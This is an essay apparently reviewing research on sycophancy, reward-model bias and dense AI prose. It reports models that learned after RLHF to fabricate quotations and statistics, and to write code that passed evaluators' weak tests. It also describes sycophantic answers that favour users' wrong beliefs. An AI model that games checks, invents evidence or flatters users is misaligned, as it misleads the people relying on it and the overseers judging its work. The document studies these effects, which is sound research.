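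### Varying opinion and style independently

A test of how sycophancy relates to sophistication would vary both the user's opinion and the style of the answer. Existing experiments already contain most of what this test needs. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), each conversation has a matched control that differs only in what the user says. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) gave its assistants the same instructions about tone, formatting and conversational style, and varied only how they responded to the user's views.

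A test could use the four answers about the capital of Australia, which are either plain or elaborate and either correct or wrong. A reward model would score all four after each of three prompts. In the first, the user thinks the capital is Canberra. In the second, the user thinks it is Sydney. In the third, the user mentions both cities without giving a view, because naming an option can itself affect a model's choice. Yao and colleagues included a similar control for this reason.

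The useful quantity is the correct answer's lead, which is its score minus the score of the wrong answer in the same style. The leads below are invented, and those in the middle column are calculated from the invented scores for the four answers.

| Style of both answers | User says Canberra | User gives no view | User says Sydney |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Elaborate | 0.9 | 0.4 | −0.1 |

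If the user believes the capital is Sydney instead of Canberra, sycophancy reduces the correct answer's lead by 1.0 in both styles. Elaborate wording reduces it by 1.1 whatever the user believes. The correct answer stays ahead when the user gives no view or when both answers are plain. But when the user believes it's Sydney and both answers are elaborate, the wrong answer wins with probability σ(0.1), or about 52%.

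The leads don't show whether the reward model likes elaborate answers in themselves, so the test should also compare the elaborate and plain versions of each answer. Across many questions, the main possible results would be:

| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Elaborate answers score higher, and the user's opinion makes no difference | Sophistication bias without sycophancy |
| Answers that agree with the user score higher, and style makes no difference | Sycophancy without sophistication bias |
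| Both raise the score, and the effects add up | Two separate biases, so correcting one would leave the other in place |
| Agreement earns more when the answer is elaborate | The biases reinforce each other, so correcting style would also reduce sycophancy |
| Elaborate answers score higher only when they agree with the user | Sophistication works as a form of flattery |
| Neither raises the score | No sign of either bias on these questions |

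The second-to-last result would be the best evidence for treating sophistication as a kind of sycophancy, and the additive result would be the best evidence against it.

Comparing the two opposite opinions with each other is safer than comparing either with the neutral prompt. Parikh found that rewording the neutral question moved average agreement from 31% to 71%, enough to change whether "right?" seemed to sway some models. The elaborate answers should also contain no extra useful facts, because such facts might justify preferring them.

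The test would need many questions. Checking whether agreement is rewarded more in elaborate answers than in plain ones means subtracting one estimated effect from another. If the two estimates are independent and equally precise, their difference has twice the standard error of their average. Detecting a difference of a given size therefore takes about four times as many questions as detecting an average effect of that size.

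Human raters should judge replies to their own beliefs, rather than to somebody else's as in Sharma and colleagues' experiment. Researchers could give people a quiz, then ask them to choose between answers to each question, whether they had got it right or wrong. But researchers can't randomly assign real beliefs, and people who think Australia's capital is Sydney may differ in other ways from those who know it is Canberra. Having each person judge answers to many questions would reduce this problem.

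The same three prompts could also test a finished assistant. Researchers would let it write its own answers and score each one for correctness and for sophistication beyond what the question needs. They should expect longer answers when the user is wrong, since a good correction often needs an explanation. If the assistant answers plainly when the user gives no view but uses jargon when the user is already right, that would be better evidence that its style depends on the user's opinion.

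## Whether preference training makes wrong answers more convincing

People miss more errors in assertive text, and they sometimes prefer a sycophantic answer to a correct one. Training an assistant on their approval could therefore make it better at convincing people of wrong answers. To test this, researchers need people to judge whether answers from before and after training are correct, and a reliable way to tell which ones are.

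Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing, using 150 hours of human judging. Their evaluators accepted many more wrong answers after RLHF than before. But other researchers later found that the setup had given the reading-comprehension model little chance of learning to answer correctly, so the result is weaker evidence about ordinary preference training than it first seemed.

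### Two tasks with known answers

The first task came from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test with passages of about 5,000 tokens. From each question's four options, Wen and colleagues kept the correct answer and the wrong answer with the most votes. The model had to choose one and argue for it.

The second task came from APPS, a collection of programming problems. The model wrote a Python program for each problem, and the program counted as correct only if it passed all the supplied tests, 34 on average.

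Each task had its own 7-billion-parameter model, which first learned from example answers. Reinforcement learning then used one of three rewards:

- For reading, a task-specific reward model learned from people's verdicts on 8,525 answers with arguments.
- Also for reading, a general reward model learned from 38,716 comparisons on Chatbot Arena.
- For programming, a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests. In a pilot, evaluators had written only 2.4 simple tests per program on average, so this rule imitated what they did.

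Only the general reward model was trained on the kind of preference pairs that developers use to train chat assistants. The programming rule involved no preferences, though its correlation with human verdicts was fairly high, at 0.59, compared with 0.63 between two people's verdicts.

Thirty-five freelancers, most of them teachers, writers, editors or college students, judged the reading answers. They had the passage and three minutes to decide. Most people take about fifteen minutes to read 5,000 tokens, so the freelancers could only search the passage for relevant parts. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programming answers. They had ten minutes and could run their own tests.

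The evaluators didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF, and nobody judged the same question twice. They also had a reason to be careful, since a correct verdict on a reading question earned $3 and an incorrect one $1.50. The researchers had removed people who simply agreed with the model in a trial round.

### More approval and more mistakes

The most direct measure of whether wrong answers have become more convincing is the false positive rate:

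false positive rate = wrong answers accepted ÷ all wrong answers

Wen and colleagues measured how often evaluators accepted wrong answers, using only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF. There were about 100 such questions in each comparison. With the general reward model, evaluators accepted about 47% of the wrong answers from before training and about 70% of those from after. Because the questions were the same both times, the rise can't come from the trained model failing on questions that are harder to judge.

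These are the results for all three rewards:

| | Reading, task-specific | Reading, general | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval, in points | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Wen and colleagues found that correctness hardly improved under any of the rewards, and that it fell by 1.8 points under the general reward model. When a model had been trained with the task-specific reward model, evaluators were wrong about its answers 58.5% of the time, which is worse than random guessing.

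A false positive rate can also rise because evaluators have become more trusting of every answer, right or wrong. The other measures make it possible to check this. Evaluators make two kinds of error: accepting wrong answers and rejecting correct ones. It follows that

share both correct and accepted = (approval − error rate + correctness) ÷ 2

Under the general reward model, the share of answers that were both approved and correct rose by only (9.4 − 7.4 − 1.8) ÷ 2 = 0.1 points. Total approval rose by 9.4 points, so 9.3 points of that increase came from wrong answers.

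Differences of this size are unlikely to be due to chance. The error rate rose for 71% of evaluators with the task-specific reward model, 76% with the general one and 90% in programming. The programming result is the least certain, because there were only ten evaluators and the rise in their error rates was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). Carelessness doesn't explain the results either, since evaluators used the full three minutes on reading answers from both models and spent slightly longer on programs written after training (558 seconds against 540).

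### How the wrong answers persuaded people

One reading question asked what would happen if funds went to open-access journals, which are free to read. Both before and after training, the model wrongly answered that publishers would have more money. Before training, it defended that answer with a general argument about subscriptions and fees. After training, it produced what looked like quotations, with named researchers and billions of dollars in economic benefits. Wen and colleagues describe this evidence as fabricated. An evaluator who accepted the answer wrote that "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct."

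The model had also invented evidence before training, but that evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. After training, it was better at choosing real fragments of the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer. Its arguments were also more consistent. Before training, it might begin by defending one option and end by defending the other, which exposed the error. The later arguments still contained faulty reasoning about causes, but it was harder to spot.

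Statistics and quotations make an argument sound expert, so these arguments resemble the sophisticated style that raters seem to reward in chat assistants. But because this part of the analysis compares individual examples, it can't show how much of the rise in false positives came from the arguments' style and how much from their invented content.

In programming, the incorrect programs a model wrote before preference training usually failed the first test an evaluator wrote. The incorrect programs it wrote after training could pass all three to five of an evaluator's tests and still fail many of the official ones. In one example, the evaluator caught the error in the earlier program, which passed 58.3% of the official tests, but missed it in the later program, which passed only 26.8%.

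The later programs were also harder to read. They had fewer helper functions, which break a program into named parts, and more complicated branches and loops. Evaluators who couldn't follow the logic relied on their tests instead. Oppenheimer's readers thought less of a writer whose text was needlessly difficult, but someone who can run a program and see it work has less reason to mark it down for being hard to read.

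Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for true correctness. Correctness rose, and the false positive rate rose much less than with the flawed rewards. On reading questions, the models' arguments were generally unconvincing because the reward did not depend on them, and evaluators often chose "unsure". This supports the view that the flawed rewards, rather than reinforcement learning in general, made wrong answers more persuasive.

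### What the re-examination found

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* presents its setup as standard, with misleading answers emerging from "innocuous practices". Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) dispute this in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* When they ran the original code with the general reward model, they got a similar result, with reward rising and accuracy falling slightly. But each trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time, which a model that was reading the passages would not do.

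The code cut each passage off after 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the shortened passages still contained enough information to answer the questions. It judged that 88.6% of the training passages and 86.4% of the validation passages did not. GPT-4o may have misjudged some cases, but it chose the correct answer more than 90% of the time when given the full passages.

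The reward models received the question, the two options and the model's answer with its argument, but not the passage. Without the passage, a reward model can't distinguish a real quotation from an invented one, so it can only score how plausible the argument sounds.

Together, these faults favoured the result the experiment was designed to detect. On most questions the policy couldn't work out the correct answer, and the reward model couldn't have recognised it. The policy could still earn more reward by guessing and defending the guess well.

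A careful reader of the original paper would have had trouble noticing this. An appendix omits the passage from its list of the reward models' inputs, but it also omits the passage from the policy's inputs, even though the policy received the beginning of it.

Chandna and colleagues then corrected the setup for the general reward model. They gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model, which meant replacing Llama 2 7B with Llama 3.1 8B, a model that could handle longer texts. They also had the policy reason before choosing an answer, instead of choosing first and then justifying it, and gave the reward model more detailed instructions. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

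Another run kept the new model and prompts but again gave the policy shortened passages and the reward model none. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which shows that the improvement required the full passages. But the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return, so either the newer model or the new prompts had been enough to remove it. Chandna and colleagues lacked the computing budget to find out which.

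The retest covered only one of the three settings, and the new prompts described a system that marks each quotation as verified or unverified. A reward model with that information can judge answers much more easily than most human raters can, so the corrected setup may be less likely than ordinary preference training to reward convincing wrong answers.

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so their result shows that the model learned to answer correctly more often, but not how convincing its remaining errors were. Suppose evaluators would have accepted 47% of its wrong answers before training and 70% after, as in the original experiment. Because accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, accepted wrong answers would have fallen from 24% of all answers to 20%. Users would be misled less often but would find the remaining errors harder to catch.

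The programming experiment had milder problems. The experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. The token limit may have encouraged denser programs, which would help explain why evaluators found them hard to read. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun this experiment, but they say they would be somewhat surprised if the limits accounted for most of the effect.

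### The reply and what survives

In a reply included in the same post, Wen and colleagues say that flaws in the reward were part of the design, because they wanted to study what happens when supervision is weak. They did not prompt the model to deceive anyone, train it on deceptive examples or explicitly reward deception. They argue that an exploitable reward doesn't make the resulting behaviour intentional, since most automatic measures of quality can also be exploited.

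They also defend the setup as realistic. Hiding the passage from the reward model imitates the position of people who don't have time to check every answer against a long document. Common reinforcement learning software cuts off long texts too, and although the largest AI companies may be able to afford training on full documents, many others can't. They do accept that intentionality is a matter of degree and that people may disagree about where to draw the line.

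The point about limited time is fair, since reward models inherit the weaknesses of hurried raters. But even hurried raters can look up a quotation, as the evaluators in this experiment could. In the earlier debate research that the reply cites as a precedent, judges who lacked the full text had other help, such as a tool that verified quotations.

The reply is less convincing about the shortened passages given to the policy. A weak judge is a normal part of preference training, but passages that omit the information the model needs for almost nine in ten questions are not. People who ask an assistant about a document normally expect it to have read the document. The claim of realism also matters because other papers have cited the experiment as a natural example of the problem, as a reader's comment on the post points out.

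Nobody has challenged the finding that people accepted more wrong answers from these trained models. Arguments that a poorly informed reward model scored highly also persuaded hurried evaluators who had the passage and could have checked them. These evaluators were different people from those who had supplied the training data.

The experiment therefore shows that optimising against a judge that can't check whether answers are true can make wrong answers more persuasive. It doesn't show whether ordinary RLHF usually does this, or how large the effect would be. The programming result is more reliable, but its reward came from passing two easy tests, so it is better evidence about verifiable-reward training with weak tests than about preferences for a style of writing.

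The danger is probably smaller on simple questions that the policy can answer, as in the Canberra example. The experiment's conditions are closer to those of an obscure factual question, where neither the policy nor the rater knows the answer, so training can at best reward a plausible one.

### Longer explanations and readers' confidence

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how the length of a model's explanation affects whether people believe its answer. In the main experiment, 179 people saw answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a small version of GPT-4o. Each person estimated the probability that each of 40 answers was correct. The questions were either multiple-choice questions on school and professional subjects or trivia, and the researchers chose them so that the models were often wrong.

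Every answer came in nine versions, which combined three levels of confidence (not sure, somewhat sure or sure) with a long explanation, a short one or none. The answer itself stayed the same, so its nine versions were either all correct or all incorrect. Across models, the median length was 64 to 115 words for long explanations and 24 to 34 for short ones. Responses without an explanation were about nine words long, such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]." Each participant saw only one version of any answer, and the versions rotated between participants.

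Long explanations made people more confident than short ones, and short ones made them more confident than no explanation. Steyvers and colleagues measured the strength of this evidence with Bayes factors, which show how many times better the data fit a real difference than no difference. The factor was 25 for long explanations versus short ones and above 100 for short explanations versus none.

Long explanations didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The probability that people gave a randomly chosen correct answer a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one averaged 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The Bayes factor of 0.23 moderately favours no difference between the two.

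This is cleaner evidence than a comparison of finished answers from different models, but the long explanations usually gave reasons, and it is sensible to trust an answer more when it comes with a good reason. However, people also trusted wrong answers more. They had little chance of judging the reasons, since many questions needed specialist knowledge and the instructions for the trivia questions forbade looking anything up. On the multiple-choice questions, participants gave their own answer after seeing the model's, and agreed with it 82% of the time. Someone who knows the subject might get more out of a long explanation.

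The models' internal probabilities contained useful information about their reliability that their explanations didn't convey. These probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with a score of about 0.75 to 0.78. In a separate experiment, people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.59 to 0.60.

Steyvers and colleagues then used the existing ratings to simulate an assistant whose wording matched its internal confidence. They kept a rating only if the explanation sounded unsure and the model had given its answer a low probability, or if it sounded sure and the probability was high. This brought people's confidence closer to the models' accuracy and helped them tell right answers from wrong ones. It did not improve participants' own answers, because knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't tell people what a better one would be.

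Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why models explain wrong answers so confidently. One is that people prefer detailed explanations, so RLHF trains models to produce more of them. The other is that a language model writes each word to fit what it has already written, so after giving an answer, it may continue with text that makes the answer look right, even without preference training. The experiment can't separate the two reasons because it didn't compare models before and after preference training.

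The second explanation may account for some of the persuasive errors in the reading-comprehension experiment, where the model stated its choice before arguing for it. But it doesn't easily explain why the false positive rate rose after RLHF, because the model answered in that order both before and after.

### Advice that readers prefer and advice that helps them

Preference training would be less of a concern if people preferred the answers that left them best informed. *It Matters How You Say It* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) compared what people preferred with what informed them best. In the study, 98 people judged whether 40 claims were true or false. After a first guess, they could ask for advice and then change their answer. They asked in 77% of cases, and their accuracy rose on average from 56% to 72%.

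The advice came in eight rhetorical patterns. The plainest, which Sabouri and colleagues call Oracle, stated the relevant evidence from Wikipedia. Scaffold Explanation led the reader to a conclusion step by step. For a claim that the Great Wall of China is made of reinforced concrete, the argument was that the wall only had to withstand swords and spears, so its builders didn't need concrete. Alternative Framing surrounded the evidence with distracting context. For a claim about the discovery of nitrogen in 1772, the advice explained why Daniel Rutherford called the gas "noxious air" that year.

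These are the gains in accuracy that the paper gives for four of the patterns:

| Pattern | What the advice did | Gain in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold Explanation | Reasoned step by step | 21.6 |
| Triggering Distrust | Added absurd details | 17.7 |
| Information Distortion | Left out or altered a key fact | 13.2 |
| Alternative Framing | Added distracting context | 10.3 (not significant) |

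Oracle also produced a large gain, though the paper is inconsistent about whether Oracle or Scaffold Explanation helped most. Questions about gaps in the evidence (Socratic Questioning) produced no improvement.

Participants then ranked the patterns and preferred Alternative Framing to each of the other seven, although its benefit was uncertain. Oracle and Scaffold Explanation ranked in the middle, with no statistically significant difference from Information Distortion and Socratic Questioning. Confidence rose under all eight patterns, including those that didn't improve accuracy.

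In their comments, participants mostly asked for short, direct advice. One said that Alternative Framing gave facts and context quickly and simply. These comments fit the research on irrelevant neuroscience, in which many readers liked extra material that was easy to follow, and they don't support the idea that people like difficult prose.

The differences between patterns are much less certain than they look in the table. Each pattern appeared with only five claims, and those five were the same for every participant. If the five claims for Scaffold Explanation happened to be easy to settle with a little help, that pattern would look effective regardless of its wording. Some patterns also gave less information than others, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rhetoric.

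Another problem is that 26 of the 40 claims were false, so a person who always answered "false" would score 65%, well above the participants' initial 56%. Advice that only made people more suspicious could therefore raise their accuracy without improving their judgment. This may be why absurd and distorted advice appeared to help. A better test would use equal numbers of true and false claims and rotate them through all the patterns.

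The mismatch between preference and accuracy occurred even though participants learned after every claim whether they had judged it correctly. Raters who compare chat answers usually get no such feedback, so they have even less chance to notice when the answers they like don't help them. A reward model trained on these participants' rankings would score the distracting advice above both the plain evidence and the step-by-step reasoning.

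## Why the prose of 2026 models became dense

Human approval can explain why an assistant adds pleasant context or sounds surer than it should. It explains less well why the newest models write sentences people struggle to follow, a complaint that became common in 2026. The style is nicknamed "Claudish", after Anthropic's programming assistant Claude Code. *Compile by Training* (2026) describes it as full of explicit contrasts, metaphors of gates, boundaries and load-bearing structure, and compounds ending in "-shaped" or "-gated". The paper also presents an online tool that translates Claudish into plain English, which completed 100,747 requests in its first twelve days. Some people were probably using it for fun, since it also translates plain English into Claudish.

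Raters don't seem to want needlessly difficult prose, since people mostly rejected the jargon in Bharadwaj and colleagues' controlled pairs. In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) instead suspect training on mathematics, code and reasoning, where a program checks the result and nobody has to understand the wording.

### What makes a sentence hard to read

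Clark and colleagues counted features that earlier experiments had linked to slow or difficult reading. These examples come from the models they tested:

| Feature | Example | Plain version |
|---|---|---|
| Object relative clause without "that" | "a first name he'd never hear anyone use" | a first name that he would never hear from anyone |
| Verb made from a noun | "calendar it" | put it in your calendar |
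| Lifeless subject with a verb for living things | "The whole conversation is eating its own tail." | The conversation keeps coming back to the same point. |
| Three or more stacked nouns | "a horror movie soundtrack generator" | something that makes soundtracks for horror movies |
| Long distance between related words | "Projects completed on weekends, during school events, or over the summer could all count." | Projects could count if students did them on weekends, during school events or over the summer. |
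| Word pair that people rarely use | "verified red against the original" | checked to make sure it fails on the original code |

In the first example, the reader has to remember "a first name" until reaching "use", with no "that" to mark the new clause. "Calendar" looks like a noun until the reader gets to "it". Readers also rely on whether a subject is alive to work out a sentence's structure, so "eats" can slow them down when its subject is a conversation. They can also group stacked nouns in more than one way, as in the headline "Squad Helps Dog Bite Victim".

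Several of these features save words, as when "calendar it" replaces "put it in your calendar." This is why Clark and colleagues suspected that something in training had pushed the models to compress their writing.

To find unusual wording, the researchers counted adjacent word pairs that never occur in a large collection of human text. They also calculated perplexity, a measure of how hard each word is to predict from the two before it. If each word in a text had a 1 in 50 chance of following the previous two, the text's perplexity would be 50.

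Related words can be farther apart in long sentences, so Clark and colleagues adjusted the distances to what they would be if every source had Wikipedia's mix of sentence lengths. They excluded sentences of more than 30 words, which may have included some of the hardest ones.

### Fourteen models and three kinds of human writing

Nine of the models were recent: Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5; the Luna, Terra and Sol versions of GPT-5.6; GLM-5; and Kimi K2.5. The other five were small open models: the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, and the base, instruction-tuned and "Think" versions of Olmo 3 7B. The Think version reasons before it answers.

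All 14 models wrote persuasive essays for seven school assignments. All except the two base versions also chatted about ten everyday topics, such as why the sky turns red at sunset, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 playing the user. The nine recent models also fixed bugs in five software projects and discussed the fixes with a simulated owner.

For human comparison texts, Clark and colleagues used film and television subtitles for chats, the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange for coding, and 2,934 highly rated essays by US students in grades 6 to 12. All nine recent models paired inanimate subjects with verbs for living things more often than people did, and used more unusual word combinations. In conversation, most of the models also put related words farther apart, stacked more nouns together, and used more object relative clauses without "that".

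The human baselines are not ideal. For lifeless subjects and unusual word combinations, the only human baseline is the student essays. A good adult columnist may also use more metaphors and rarer word pairs than a twelve-year-old and still be easy to read. Subtitles are mostly short spoken lines, so they are an odd standard for advice about whether to rent or buy a home. Good adult explanations of the same ten topics would have been a fairer comparison.

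Clark and colleagues also didn't measure whether anyone found the text difficult. Some of the sentences they print are easy. For example, few readers would struggle to understand Opus 5's phrase "the cell phone policy you are considering", although it contains an object relative clause without "that". A high count therefore suggests that a text may be difficult, but it could overstate the problem.

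### Into Japanese and back

A model may use an unusual phrase because the topic requires it. To separate wording from content, Clark and colleagues used a program to translate each sentence into Japanese and back into English, which produces a paraphrase if the meaning survives. For example, "calendar it" might come back as "put it on the calendar". If a feature is rarer in the paraphrases than in the original sentences, the model used it where another wording was available.

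In nearly all the recent models, unusual word pairs became rarer after translation in chat, coding and essays. Verbs made from nouns, inanimate subjects and object relative clauses without "that" also mostly became rarer, while clauses with "that" became more common. Stacked nouns and long distances between related words became rarer in chat and coding but hardly changed in essays. Clark and colleagues speculate that long exchanges encourage compression more than a single prompt does.

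The differences in word pairs and perplexity were absent or small for both Llama models and the Olmo base model. They were larger for the instruction-tuned version of Olmo and larger still for Think, where they were as large as in the recent commercial models. The initial training on web text can't easily explain this increase, because all three Olmo versions share it.

However, the later training of these versions differed in several ways, so the rise doesn't show that verifiable rewards were responsible. Olmo Think also ran without the system prompt that Clark and colleagues wrote for it. For the chats, that prompt included an instruction to be natural in a casual conversation, and its absence could explain some of the model's denser prose in the chats. The prompt for the essays only named the assistant and its maker, so leaving it out probably mattered less.

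The larger worry is that machine translation tends to replace unusual wording with common wording in any text. The best evidence against this is that the same program changed Llama's prose only slightly. But the experiment needed human writing as a control. If translation into Japanese and back removed as many unusual word pairs from good journalism as from Claude's prose, the test would only show that both have distinctive wording.

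The choice of Japanese could also affect particular features. Japanese relative clauses have no equivalent of "that" or "which", so the program must either add one or leave it out when translating back into English. If it usually adds one, it will produce the reported pattern whatever text it receives. Japanese also uses inanimate subjects with active verbs less freely than English does. Clark and colleagues repeated the procedure with Russian and with a second translation program, but they report only response length for these versions.

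Translation can also change the meaning. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark that tests language models with round-trip translation, includes a sentence about "raining cats and dogs" because a literal translation loses the meaning of heavy rain. Similarly, "verified red" could come back in more common words but as a remark about colour.

### Charging a model for every token

Clark and colleagues also ran a training experiment to test whether pressure to be brief can change a model's grammar. They gave Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, the parts of an event and rewarded it for combining them into one correct sentence. If the parts are "he", "mail", "a book" and "the kids", two correct answers are:

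- He mailed the kids a book.
- He mailed a book to the kids.

The reward was

reward = correctness × format − λ × number of tokens

Correctness and format are each 1 or 0, and λ is the penalty per token. A program checked that every part was present and in the right role, and accepted either word order. If λ is 0.01, and each word and the full stop count as one token, the first sentence scores 1 − 0.07 = 0.93 and the second scores 1 − 0.08 = 0.92.

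At each step of training, the model wrote 16 sentences for each of eight events. The algorithm compared each sentence's reward with the average for the same event and made the above-average sentences more likely. Suppose all 16 sentences are correct and half use the shorter form. The average reward is then 0.925, so each short sentence is 0.005 above it and each long one is 0.005 below. The difference is tiny, but it favors the shorter form every time, and training ran for 500 steps.

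Some runs also had a KL penalty with a strength of 0.04. Lambert's formula for the best policy then predicts how far the model should move. One saved token multiplies the odds of the shorter sentence by e^(λ/0.04). For a model that was equally likely to write either sentence at the start, this gives:

| Charge per token (λ) | Share of shorter sentences under the best policy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
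| 0.01 | 56% |
| 0.03 | 68% |
| 0.1 | 92% |

In the real runs with a KL penalty, the model also chose the shorter form gradually more often as the length penalty increased. Without the KL penalty, every run chose the shorter form almost exclusively at any length penalty. Where "that" was optional, as in "the book (that) the professor wrote", the model left it out more than 98% of the time. People use both forms and tend to include "that" when the words after it are less predictable.

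The habit spread only a little. The model also began to drop "that" after "sure" and "so", which it had not been trained to do. Clark and colleagues then tested four unrelated choices, and only one changed. The model came to prefer "the old house's roof" to "the roof of the old house", and only in runs without the KL penalty. Among the choices that did not change, for example, the model became no more likely to shorten "in order to" to "to".

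This is good evidence that a penalty for length can change grammar without any instruction to write densely. But "He mailed the kids a book" is as easy to read as the longer version. The experiment didn't test whether the same penalty produces verbs like "calendar" or long stacks of nouns, and a much larger model might respond differently.

The results also suggest that the length penalty, more than the automatic checker, caused the dense style. Without a length penalty or a KL penalty, the runs ended up choosing the shorter form anywhere from 0% to 100% of the time, so rewarding only correctness left the style to chance. Verifiable rewards may let a model drift into a style that people find strange, but something else has to make that style compressed. Clark and colleagues suggest that limits on how much text a model can handle at once could do this. They could not observe the training of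 the commercial models, so they don't know whether those models faced a similar pressure.

### Explanations written for other models

On 23 September 2026, the day after the release of Opus 5.5, Jackson Kernion, an engineer who works on fine-tuning Claude at Anthropic, gave a related explanation for why Opus 4.6 had been the last Claude model to write really well. He said that Anthropic had optimised later models more for mathematics and code, and had trained them heavily on writing technical explanations for other AI models. He considered the training on technical explanations the main cause of Claudish. The fullest account of his remarks is a Chinese news story, 凤凰网's *Anthropic工程师解释为何Claude写作变差* (2026), which paraphrases and translates them.

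Kernion compared the result to autistic people who talk only with one another and develop a way of speaking that works well among themselves but is hard for outsiders to follow. A language model has far more working memory than a person and picks up subtler information, so it can use prose that overloads a human reader. Kernion thinks that developers who train a model more on mathematics and code must also give more reward for concise, readable explanations.

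Clark and colleagues suggest that no reader shaped the prose, while Kernion suggests that it was shaped by the wrong kind of reader, a model. The difference matters for length because a penalty on tokens favours short text, but a model reading an explanation may accept a long one if it contains the information. Kernion's account is also closer to ordinary preference training if LLM judges scored the explanations. Most of the judges that Ghate and colleagues tested preferred prose that was harder to read.

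Kernion knows how Anthropic trained these models, which outside researchers don't. But he was speaking for the company about a fault in its products, just after it had released an improved version, and he gave no experimental results. His explanation is best treated as informed testimony about Claude. It provides little evidence about GPT, GLM or Kimi, which showed many of the same features.

### The change in Opus 5.5

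Kernion said that Anthropic had found a better balance with Opus 5.5, though he did not claim that it wrote better than Opus 4.6. Clark and colleagues' counts support his claim about balance. Opus 5.5 scored lower than Opus 5 in 19 of 21 comparisons, which covered seven measures of difficulty in each of the three settings. In eight of these, the 95% intervals for the two models didn't overlap. The comparisons are not independent, because many of them use the same conversations, but chance alone is unlikely to explain such a consistent fall.

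The marketing agency Graphite found a similar change in vocabulary. *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the agency compared articles by ten models with human articles on 9,974 matched topics. On its measure of how far a model's use of words differs from people's, Opus 5.5 scored 0.052 and Opus 5 scored 0.064. Opus 5.5's articles still used 2,548 words, phrases and sentence patterns at least twice as often as human ones did. Graphite's *AI Tells* (2026) reports that GPT's word choice has been moving further from human writing. This measure doesn't show difficulty, since a model could differ from people by using simpler words.

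Claude Opus 5.5 writes more plainly than Opus 5 and is also better at programming, so dense prose isn't an unavoidable result of programming skill. Park (2026), in *Anthropic, Claude Opus 5.5 출시*, a Korean summary of the launch material, reports that Opus 5.5 scored 66.4% on a test of agentic coding, compared with 52.3% for Opus 5. Park also writes that Opus 5.5 puts the most important information first and uses less jargon, in response to the most common feedback on Opus 5. Users' complaints therefore seem to have made Claude's prose plainer, which is the opposite of what we would expect if people's approval had made it dense. But people who complain may want something different from people who are paid to rate answers.

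### Evidence that human feedback plays a part

Human feedback seems to affect word choice. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Why does ChatGPT "delve" so much?*, identified 21 words, including "delve" and "intricate", whose rise in scientific abstracts probably came from language models. They found no evidence that the models' architecture or training text caused the overuse. Their comparison of models was consistent with a role for human feedback, but people in their online experiment may have reacted differently to "delve" than to the other words. In their later experiment, which imitated the rating process, people systematically preferred versions of a text that included certain overused words.

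This is more direct evidence about raters than anything in Clark and colleagues' work, but it concerns single words. "Delve" may sound learned without making a sentence much harder to follow.

In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart and colleagues (2025) compared the grammar and vocabulary of human writing with those of text from several versions of Llama 3 and GPT-4o. Instruction-tuned models differed from people more than base models did, and they tended to write in a dense style with many nouns, using phrases like "the implementation of the policy" instead of "carrying out the policy". This style predates the models of 2026, so training on verifiable rewards can't be its only source.

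But instruction tuning includes imitating example answers as well as learning from preferences, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of raters. Claudish also seems to differ from the style in Clark and colleagues' study, where the instruction-tuned Llama model used few unusual word pairs and was close to the student essays. Earlier training may have given assistants a formal, noun-heavy manner, and later training may have added the odd verbs and missing words that make Claudish hard to read.

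The timing weakly supports this reading. Developers had been training assistants on human preferences for years before these complaints became common, so something else probably changed, and more training on mathematics and code is a good candidate. However, stronger optimisation can also make an old preference much more visible, as it does with the preference for longer answers. The best test would be to train several copies of one model with different mixtures of human feedback, verifiable rewards, length penalties and AI readers, then compare their prose. Clark and colleagues say they lacked the means to study post-training on that scale.

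### How an answer can be both long and compressed

An answer can sound expert because it says too much or because it leaves too much out. Here are three invented answers to the question of why a phone gets warm while it charges:

| | Answer | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Some of the electricity turns into heat on its way into the battery. | 13 |
| Long-winded | There are several factors to consider when a phone becomes warm during charging. The most important is that some of the electricity turns into heat on its way into the battery. Understanding this process can help you to look after your device. | 42 |
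| Compressed | Charge-path resistance bleeds input power as heat. | 7 |

Raters who mistake length for thoroughness push a model towards long-winded answers. Penalizing the model for each token it uses pushes it towards compressed answers that read like notes between engineers. A reader who can't follow such an answer may assume that the subject is difficult.

These pressures don't necessarily cancel out, because an answer's length and the density of its sentences are different things. Suppose a reward adds 0.08 for each extra fact and subtracts 0.01 per token. Including a fact that takes 12 tokens to explain lowers the total by 0.04, but if the model can compress the explanation to 6 tokens, including it raises the total by 0.02. Learning to compress can therefore make an answer longer, because including more facts increases the reward.

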